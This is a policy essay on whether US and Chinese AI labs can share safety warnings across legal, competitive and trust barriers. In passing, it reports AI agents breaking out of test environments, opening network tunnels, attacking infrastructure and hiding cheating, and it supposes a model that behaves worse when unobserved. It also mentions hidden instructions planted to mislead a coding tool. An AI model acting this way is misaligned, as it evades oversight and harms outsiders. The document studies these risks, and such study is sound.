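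The 2021 Data Security Law covers any record of information, including a test transcript, and sorts data by its importance and the harm a leak could cause. "Important data" is data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before sending such data abroad. But under the Network Data Security Regulation, in force since January 2025, a company has to seek this assessment only if the authorities have told it that its data is important or have published a notice covering it. A lab can therefore probably send ordinary test results abroad without an assessment, but it might need one for a set of answers about dangerous pathogens.

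The Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. CAISI is a testing body, so this ban probably wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from answering its technical questions. The ban could stop the lab from answering a BIS investigator looking into chip smuggling.

China's State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, defines a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that officials have designated through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set period. An alarming finding is therefore not a state secret unless officials designate it as one. They are most likely to do so when the government took part in the work. If CAICT tested the Hangzhou model with help from a weapons institute, for example, officials could classify the result, much as American officials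 could in a similar case. The 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive matters that government bodies and other public institutions come across in their work. These could include CAICT's unpublished test results.

### The 2026 framework and the national emergency plan

The government's newer documents on AI risk describe the danger more directly, but they don't create a clear duty to warn anyone. On September 14, 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its AI safety framework under CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer had already found growing concern about loss of control in the second version. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed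 and direction of its development. The framework lists preventing loss of control among its five principles and has a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

The framework is guidance rather than law, so ignoring it carries no legal penalty. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compares it to a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. Chinese developers still have good reason to follow it, because a regulator deciding how strictly to treat a company after an accident may well ask whether it had followed the guidance on agents.

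Some experts who explained the framework to state media discussed passing on warnings. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance suggested that industry bodies send news of incidents and other shareable knowledge to security companies and their customers. This would help a Chinese bank that uses a faulty model, but Tang did not mention other model developers or anyone abroad.

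China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, Karson and Koh report. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan, so officials have to take it seriously. But it mainly covers how the government should organise itself in a crisis, and does not set a deadline or form specifically for AI labs to report a dangerous model. Karson and Koh consider AI incident reporting underdeveloped in both China and the United States.

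### Which agency would hear, and could it tell anyone abroad?

The Hangzhou lab would report a security flaw to MIIT, a serious incident usually to CAC's provincial office, and the result of a government test to whichever body ordered it. If the lab decided that its finding fitted none of the legal categories, it might not have to tell any of these bodies.

MIIT has to pass vulnerability reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the organisations with access to CNCERT/CC's database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor with links to a major hack of an American health insurer. If a Chinese engineer found a flaw in GPT-6 and told both OpenAI and MIIT, OpenAI might have to fix it before Chinese intelligence learned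 how to use it.

Cary and Del Rosso also cite Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new rules were a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend. In the Log4j case, the Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before it became public.

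CNCERT/CC could also send a warning abroad. It has incident-response agreements with teams in 31 countries, but the list is not public, so it is unclear whether the United States is on it. An AI incident reported to CAC could be passed abroad through the foreign ministry, and Karson and Koh suggest these two bodies as possible hosts for an official channel. CnAISDA has the foreign contacts, but all its members are under state supervision, according to DigiChina. The reporting rules do not require any of these bodies to warn a foreign developer. An official who wanted to do so would probably need permission from superiors, and could get into more trouble for sending a warning than for withholding it.

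### Do the rules silence Chinese labs?

The published record makes it hard to argue that Chinese rules prevent labs from discussing AI risks abroad. Four years after MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud, a team linked to Alibaba published the ROME paper, which described an agent opening a tunnel out of Alibaba Cloud's network. MiniMax announced that M4 had attacked its own infrastructure. In September 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot were invited to brief the UN Security Council on AI and international security (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), though a speech to diplomats is no substitute for a technical warning.

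These cases show what the authorities tolerate, but outsiders cannot count the findings that labs withheld. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for about 95 percent of Chinese releases. Fear of the law could explain this, but so could companies running few tests or seeing no commercial benefit in publishing the results. American law does not stop xAI from publishing safety results, yet xAI's grade for risk assessment is only slightly better than the Chinese companies' grades.

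Security research offers a better test, because software companies publicly credit the people who report flaws to them. Scott and colleagues used these credits to check whether Chinese researchers reported fewer flaws after the 2021 rules. Reports from China to Microsoft did fall, but American sanctions or other Chinese laws might also have caused the drop. Reports to Red Hat fell before anyone is known to have heard of the new rules, and later recovered. The researchers found no clear effect on reports to Apple or VMware. The study covered only the rules' first year, so it could have missed a slower decline.

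According to Cary and Del Rosso, the same study showed that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States put them on the Entity List. If so, American rules may have stopped more Chinese warnings from reaching American companies than Chinese rules have.

The written law would clearly bar the Hangzhou lab from privately sending OpenAI an unfixed security flaw in the lab's own product, but caution could keep the lab from sharing much more. Its managers know that MIIT punished Alibaba without publicly explaining why, that the police ministry had already kept Chinese hackers away from foreign contests, and that the head of the security company Qihoo 360 once called software flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried that Alibaba's treatment would deter other researchers from reporting flaws in the normal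 way. A manager who isn't sure whether a strange test result is a vulnerability can avoid the question by not sharing the result.

MIIT could remove much of this doubt with a short notice confirming that findings about a model's behaviour are not vulnerabilities unless they include a working attack. Without that notice, the Hangzhou lab's safest course is to tell the ministry straight away and publish once it has a fix. American developers would then wait a few days for the finding if the lab could filter out the behaviour, but many months if it had to train a new model.

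## Would sharing help a rival, and would the rival believe it?

A plain warning would give a rival little technical help, but the rival would have good reasons to doubt it. A test that the rival can run on its own model is much more convincing, though it reveals more. A full remedy reveals the most, so a lab has the most reason to worry about competition when sharing one.

### Four risks for the sender

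Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could hurt the country or company that takes part.

- The work could advance AI capabilities generally, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to American networks, for instance, researchers would need to know a lot about those networks.
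- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures, including company safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research.

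| Research area | Advances capabilities generally | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

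Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because writing down what both sides already know reveals little to either. Verification is nearly as safe because the two sides can agree in advance which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Still, an inspector counting chips in a data centre might also learn how the building is guarded, and a rival that helped design the checking system could add a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws.

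Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test of a dangerous skill has to get the model to use that skill. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A tester who shares a technique like that also shares a way to make a model more capable. A score on a dangerous task can also guide someone trying to make a model better at it.

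Encouragingly, Bucknall and colleagues rated no area worse than moderate risk, but they did not try to weigh the benefits of sharing. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, whereas an alarming result is useful only if the recipient doesn't already know it.

### A warning, a test and a remedy

The same scale can help a lab decide how much of a single finding to share. Suppose the San Francisco lab, whose model writes attack code only when it sees no sign that it is being tested, is deciding what to send to Hangzhou. It could send one sentence describing the problem. It could add pairs of requests that differ only in whether they look like a test, with instructions for scoring the answers. Or it could send the training method that removed the behaviour. The ratings below are rough estimates.

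| Risk | Bare warning | Reproducible test | Full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities generally | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Moderate |
| Advances the rival's in particular | Minimal, unless it reveals progress | Minimal to moderate | Moderate |
| Exposes sensitive information | Minimal | Minimal, but moderate for hacking or weapons | Minimal to moderate |
| Creates openings for harm | Minimal | Moderate if it contains a working attack | Minimal to moderate |

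The Hangzhou lab would learn from the sentence where to look, but nothing about how to build a model. The test reveals more, but the San Francisco lab could reduce the risk by replacing the requests for attack code with requests for something less dangerous that models also usually refuse. The new test would still show whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that someone is watching, although it might miss a fault that appears only with requests for attack code.

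The remedy is harder to share without helping a rival. A training method that stops a model from behaving differently in tests than in real use probably also makes it more reliable, which customers pay for. Other remedies are much safer to share. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and stops it from attacking strangers' servers protects outsiders without making the agent more capable.

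### What a warning reveals about progress

Even a one-sentence warning can tell a rival something valuable, because a lab that has found a dangerous ability must have a model with that ability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem mathematically. (This is Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing, not Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter.) In the model, a lab has solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders, such as the people who maintain vulnerable software, can act on the warning, but a rival lab also sees it and decides whether to speed up its own research.

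Ding illustrates the model with invented numbers. A lab that has found a danger has a 70 percent chance of being at an advanced stage, compared with 10 percent for a lab that hasn't. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 units if the first lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. In either case it loses 3 units, or 6 once the warning has confirmed the danger, because it then knows that rushing is riskier. If the rival learned of every such finding, it would gain 7 units on average by speeding up and lose 6, so it would speed up even if it fully believed the warning.

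Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 percent of the advanced labs that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, but the warnings still make an accident slightly less likely because the defenders' work reduces the risk more than the rival's haste increases it. With a larger reward, more labs publish, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings make an accident slightly more likely.

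Some evidence suggests that labs react to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about progress, though, rather than danger. After Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users access to hacking tools, but Ding points out that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

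In the model, when labs can also report to defenders without the rival finding out, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of the remaining public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. Such a confidential channel would work well for a flaw in widely used software, but not for the hidden behaviour, because the Hangzhou lab is both the rival and the only defender that can repair its own model.

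Ding's model also leaves out the main reason to warn DeepSeek, which is that DeepSeek could check its own AI model for the same fault. The rival in Ding's model can choose only how fast to go. Warnings would look considerably better if it could also run that check. A warning also reveals less when everyone already knows roughly who is ahead. American labs publish test scores whenever they launch a model, so a warning about a model already on sale would tell DeepSeek little about their progress, though a warning about an unreleased model would tell it more.

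A Chinese lab has a similar worry and also faces a political risk. If it told an American lab that its own internal model had learned to break out of test environments, American officials might conclude that China was closer to the frontier than they had thought and tighten chip export controls.

### Does a safer rival race faster?

The main argument for accepting these risks is that an accident in either country could harm both. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and a website used by developers worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), estimated in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The owners of those computers would be harmed whichever country had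 trained the agents. As a precedent for helping a rival out of self-interest, Bucknall and colleagues cite the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons.

But a rival that feels safer may race faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but they don't race at all if it is high. An American safety fix that made Chinese development much less dangerous could therefore remove one of the few reasons for either side to slow down.

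But keeping a finding secret slows a rival only if the rival already knows about the danger and can't fix it. If the Hangzhou lab hasn't noticed that its model hides a dangerous behaviour, it will carry on at full speed even if the San Francisco lab says nothing. A warning would give it a reason to slow down, and a remedy would remove that reason. So the racing argument counts against sharing some remedies, but if anything it supports sharing warnings.

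It is less certain whether the lab would slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done earlier. A game is weak evidence of what Moonshot's board would decide, but Chinese developers are behind, and they would lose hard-won ground if they paused.

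If Chinese managers think like the players, they are more likely to accept a remedy that doesn't slow them down than a warning that calls for a delay. This strengthens the case for sharing monitors and ways of isolating agents, which prevent accidents without making models more capable. The players also paid attention to each other's behaviour, which suggests that an American lab would be more persuasive if it had delayed its own release first.

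### The distillation accusations

A Chinese developer that receives a warning also has to decide whether to trust the sender. In September 2026, relations between the two countries' developers gave it little reason to.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory, this copying is the core of the companies' strategy, and Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The companies allegedly got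 around regional restrictions by routing requests through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations".

FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) traces similar accusations by American companies back to January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek shortly after the launch of R1. More than a year later, members of the Frontier Model Forum began working together to catch distillers.

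China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions". According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the specific reports but urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations.

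The ministry's defence doesn't answer the most specific charge, because distillation can be an ordinary technique and still break a supplier's terms of use, especially if the customer hides who it is. But a sceptical Chinese reader could easily notice that the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may only have been careless about dates.

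The advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. It also reports that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. For safety warnings, this recommendation matters more than who is right, because an engineer at DeepSeek knows that the American government has publicly encouraged American labs to send Chinese companies misleading material. If one of those labs then sends a technical warning, the engineer has good reason to ask whether it is genuine.

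American engineers also have reason to be suspicious. The advisory claims that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic's security staff would hesitate to run test files from MiniMax on the company's network.

### A call to slow down, and how it sounded in China

Four days after the advisory, Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face intrusion had shown how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed three steps.

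1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

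The essay also argues that a well-designed slowdown need not make the United States lose its lead. Lim and Kok quote Amodei's belief that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on advanced chips. His company, Anthropic, had already taken this position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which urged America and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

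The chief executive who warned China about a shared danger was also asking his government to keep China behind. Those positions are consistent if he thinks both that AI is dangerous and that an authoritarian government would misuse it. But a reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the warning was meant to reduce the danger or to keep China behind.

*US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the calls as an attempt to maintain market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and stricter tests would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them. The article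 also points out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to list on the stock exchange, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

Some Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules written in its favour. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive had earlier described the Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing". Chinese readers could have noticed that President Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month.

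A Fudan University analysis of a pause that Anthropic proposed in June was more measured. It described the reasoning as pragmatic, since a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, but it also devoted a section to Anthropic's "early construction of an AI safety narrative". Gabriel Wagner, who writes many of Concordia AI's briefs, told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume. The AI safety framework that China released the same week covers several of the dangers in the essay.

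The Global Times commentary is about Anthropic's motives, which do not settle whether a more capable swarm could take over the internet, since a company can profit from a true warning. Its motives still matter because a company that profits from warnings may issue them when the danger is small or absent. Amodei offered some evidence against that suspicion. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he opened the company to outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, proposes legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Admissions and commitments that put the sender at a disadvantage are more convincing than general statements about danger.

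### How much should a warning change the receiver's mind?

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how distrust weakens a warning and how a test can make up for it. Suppose the lab in Hangzhou thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a particular hazard. It believes there is a 90 percent chance that an American rival would warn it if the hazard were real, and a 30 percent chance if it were not. The 30 percent covers both honest mistakes and attempts to slow a competitor down.

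The lab then receives a warning along with a test. If the hazard is real, the test will show it 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, the test will wrongly show it 5 percent of the time. The sums are easiest to follow with 2,000 such cases.

| Stage | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| The rival sends a warning | 180 | 540 | 25% |
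| The test also shows the hazard | 162 | 27 | 86% |

The warning raises the lab's estimate of the chance that the hazard is real from 10 to 25 percent, so a false alarm still seems three times as likely. An engineer would struggle to persuade managers to postpone a launch on those odds. After a successful test, the estimate rises to about 86 percent, and the managers would need a good reason to go ahead.

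Suppose the lab distrusts the sender so much that it expects a warning as often when the hazard is absent as when it is present. Its belief that the hazard is real then stays at 10 percent after a warning. If it runs the test anyway and finds the hazard, its belief rises to 67 percent. To reach 86 percent from a warning alone, the lab would have to think that its rival sends false warnings less than 2 percent of the time, and few companies trust a competitor that much.

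A bare warning can still be useful, because the lab doesn't need to be convinced before it runs a check. Testing takes an afternoon, while releasing a dangerous model could do serious harm, so even a 10 percent chance that the warning is right justifies the effort. The warning has to be believable enough that someone runs the test, and specific enough that they know what to look for. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point about the official alert system Washington had proposed, telling Lim and Kok that it rests on shared vulnerabilities and doesn't require the two sides to establish strategic trust first.

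### What checkable evidence costs

The 86 percent figure assumes that the rival sent the test in good faith. A rival that wanted to delay the Hangzhou lab could send a test that most models fail for harmless reasons. If the test wrongly flagged half of the models without the hazard, instead of 5 percent of them, a positive result would raise the lab's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 25 percent to only about 38 percent. The lab can protect itself by running the test on several models, including some it has good reason to think are sound, and by reading the answers as well as the score. It should also run the test on an isolated machine in case the files are malicious.

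Every detail that makes a test easier to check also reveals more about the sender's methods. The failed runs that would let the Hangzhou lab reproduce a result may include a working attack or a trick for getting better performance from a model. A test can also backfire if it fails to show the hazard. The Hangzhou lab should then put the probability that the hazard is real at about 3 percent, below its starting estimate, and it may ignore the next message.

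Better verification could reduce this drawback. Bucknall and colleagues describe audits whose reported results outsiders can confirm, and early secure systems that run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. With such a system, the San Francisco lab might let the Hangzhou lab run a sensitive test without giving it the questions, or prove that a San Francisco model had failed without sharing the model itself. These methods are still immature, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

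An American lab could check Z.ai's report of a fault in an open-weight model by testing the model itself. But if OpenAI reported a fault in an unreleased model, Z.ai could only look for a similar fault in its own models, and finding none would not show whether OpenAI had told the truth.

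## Can scientists' dialogues and personal ties carry a warning?

Scientists from China and the West have met regularly since 2023 and have agreed on much, but there is no public sign that participants shared an unpublished finding at any of these meetings. Personal ties can work faster, since an engineer can send a former classmate a public result the same day and explain why it matters. But the engineer needs the employer's permission to share anything confidential, and both governments have made even lawful contact risky for the people best placed to make it.

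### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four professors started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them. At each one, a few dozen scientists and policy experts talk for two or three days and sign a joint statement. IDAIS's published lists of signatories for the first four dialogues show which companies had someone there.

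| Dialogue | What the statement called for | Signatories from frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | None listed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously | Zhipu's chief executive, ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety assurance, research on verification | Zhipu's chief scientist, an Anthropic researcher |
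| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks and monitoring for models that may deceive, verifiable red lines | A StepFun co-founder, the same Anthropic researcher |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tsinghua's announcements mention none |

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements. Zhipu, now Z.ai, took part more often than any other Chinese developer, but it has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so it is also the one American labs can legally share the least with in private.

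The Shanghai dialogue would have been a good place to pass on a warning. Its subject was AI deception, which includes the hidden behaviour in the opening example. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Xudong Pan of the Fudan self-replication study, the head of FAR.AI, and two officials from CAICT, an arm of a Chinese ministry that tests Chinese models and usually withholds the models' names. Together they probably knew of several unpublished results, but anyone who described one would have been telling both a competitor and the ministry. The statement relies on what it calls emerging evidence of deception, with case studies, and nothing suggests that any of this was new to the participants.

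After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Concordia AI also reports that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who attended the Shanghai dialogue, held private meetings around the conference there. These conversations could reach people with the authority to delay a release, which a newsletter seldom does, but the scientists are known to have brought them only a set of principles.

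The principles do seem to have spread beyond the dialogues. The Beijing statement made autonomous self-replication a red line, and nine months later the Fudan team put "self-replicating red line" in the title of its paper. Early warning thresholds were on the agenda in Venice, and the phrase appeared the following year in the founding document of CnAISDA. Fu Ying, CnAISDA's main spokesperson, had signed the Venice statement. Both phrases are also used outside the dialogues, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The Carnegie Endowment argues more broadly that the presence of prominent Chinese figures at international forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China.

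The statements also call for better ways to exchange warnings. The Venice text, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called for experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. The London text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential" for sharing signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It focuses on criminals and terrorists, and predicts that groups with few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. A lab that found a problem in its own model would need a different arrangement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only as one of the broader challenges ahead.

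The dialogues are also too infrequent to carry urgent news. The last two intervals were roughly ten and nine months, so a finding made at a random time would have waited four or five months on average for the next meeting. The London dialogue ended on April 19, 2026, about five weeks before an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board. Participants can call each other between meetings, and these contacts may be more useful than the statements the dialogues produce.

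### Geneva and other unofficial meetings

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. There they met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work on Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the talks. The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals, some of which fed into the 2023 AI summit in Britain. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

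The American labs met Chinese academics in Geneva, and the Chinese developers met Western academics in Beijing a few months later. Only the Venice and Shanghai dialogues are known to have included employees of frontier developers from both countries, with just one or two from each side. Someone in Geneva may have described an unpublished result. Confidentiality makes that easier to do but impossible to check, and the newspaper's account doesn't mention it.

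The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on the subject is probably the one that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held since 2019. It deals mainly with AI in national security, and five years of meetings have produced, among other things, a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", so the two sides can easily misread each other's warnings.

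Both institutions were still working on the problem in autumn 2026. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre suggested regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Two weeks later, at a Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test a model that recognises tests and how to build a sandbox that models cannot escape, two problems that appear throughout the known cases. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted to begin with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents already public.

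Chan's proposal is useful because engineers in a technical meeting could ask about details that public reports leave out. A Chinese engineer might have had many questions that OpenAI's public August report on the Hugging Face intrusion didn't answer. An OpenAI engineer at the meeting could answer the ones that the company had cleared, and could ask the ROME team which model had opened the tunnel.

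Most unofficial meetings don't include anyone who could respond to a warning. In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum and two Chinese research centres held a workshop at Fudan University. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), nearly twenty people from universities and research organisations discussed regulation, international agreements and ways for the two countries to verify each other's claims. They reached a "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions". The account names no one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or an American frontier developer.

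A larger, more technical meeting took place in Singapore that May. Its report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), lists Pan of Fudan and an employee of Huawei among its contributors. According to the abstract, reposted in *Kavli Affiliate* (2026), the more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of frontier developers. The abstract also describes an agreed list of the most important research problems, with a new focus on autonomous agents. A developer could learn from such a list what other people are worried about, but not which models had recently failed.

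### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that attended the British summit in 2023 commissioned a regular scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition and had full control of the text. 29 countries and three international bodies each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the report the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

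The report synthesises existing evidence, and a full edition appears about once a year, so it is better suited to making findings credible than to announcing them. A manager in Hangzhou who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating can read how an international group with no product to sell assessed the same evidence.

China was among the countries that supported the report's 2026 edition, but the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a critical blog post. American labs can still read the report, but a Chinese official might wonder why the US government would not endorse a document that relies so heavily on American research.

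### The Security Council meeting

*DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 22 that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic in New York. It cited a Reuters story based on two sources. Zhang wrote the next day that Moonshot was also expected. The briefing would have been a rare chance to hear the leading developers of both countries discuss loss of control in the same room.

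The two Chinese companies probably didn't address the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, names four briefers: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes speeches by the same four. As China's state news agency, Xinhua had good reason to mention any Chinese company that spoke, so the omission is fairly good evidence that neither did. Their representatives may still have attended.

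All four speakers wanted better exchange of findings, and they proposed different versions of it.

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats.
- Amodei proposed notifications of incidents that matter for global security.
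- Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

Delangue's proposal would give other developers the most. OpenAI's public report illustrated its agents' messages with an invented example, whereas Hugging Face's timeline of the attack covers about 17,600 actions. A Chinese lab could use real traces to train a monitor. The traces would also contain working attacks, so a company would have to remove a good deal before publishing them.

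Reports of the meeting don't suggest that anyone disclosed a new safety finding. Bengio told the ambassadors that agents had escaped containment and altered answers to hide their cheating, but both were already known. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the governments also disagreed on what to do, with the United States rejecting international controls and China calling for shared governance. A televised meeting of ambassadors is a poor place for technical detail, but an engineer in Beijing who needs a manager's approval to spend a week on sandboxes could cite the meeting in the request.

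### Who has ties to both countries?

Many AI researchers have studied or worked in both countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2022 and found that 47 percent had earned their first degree in China. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone grew up and does not establish citizenship.

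Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who came to America have stayed. In 2025 Carnegie researchers followed up 100 who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at an American institution. Seven of the first 11 researchers Meta announced for its superintelligence lab that year were born in China, according to The New York Times.

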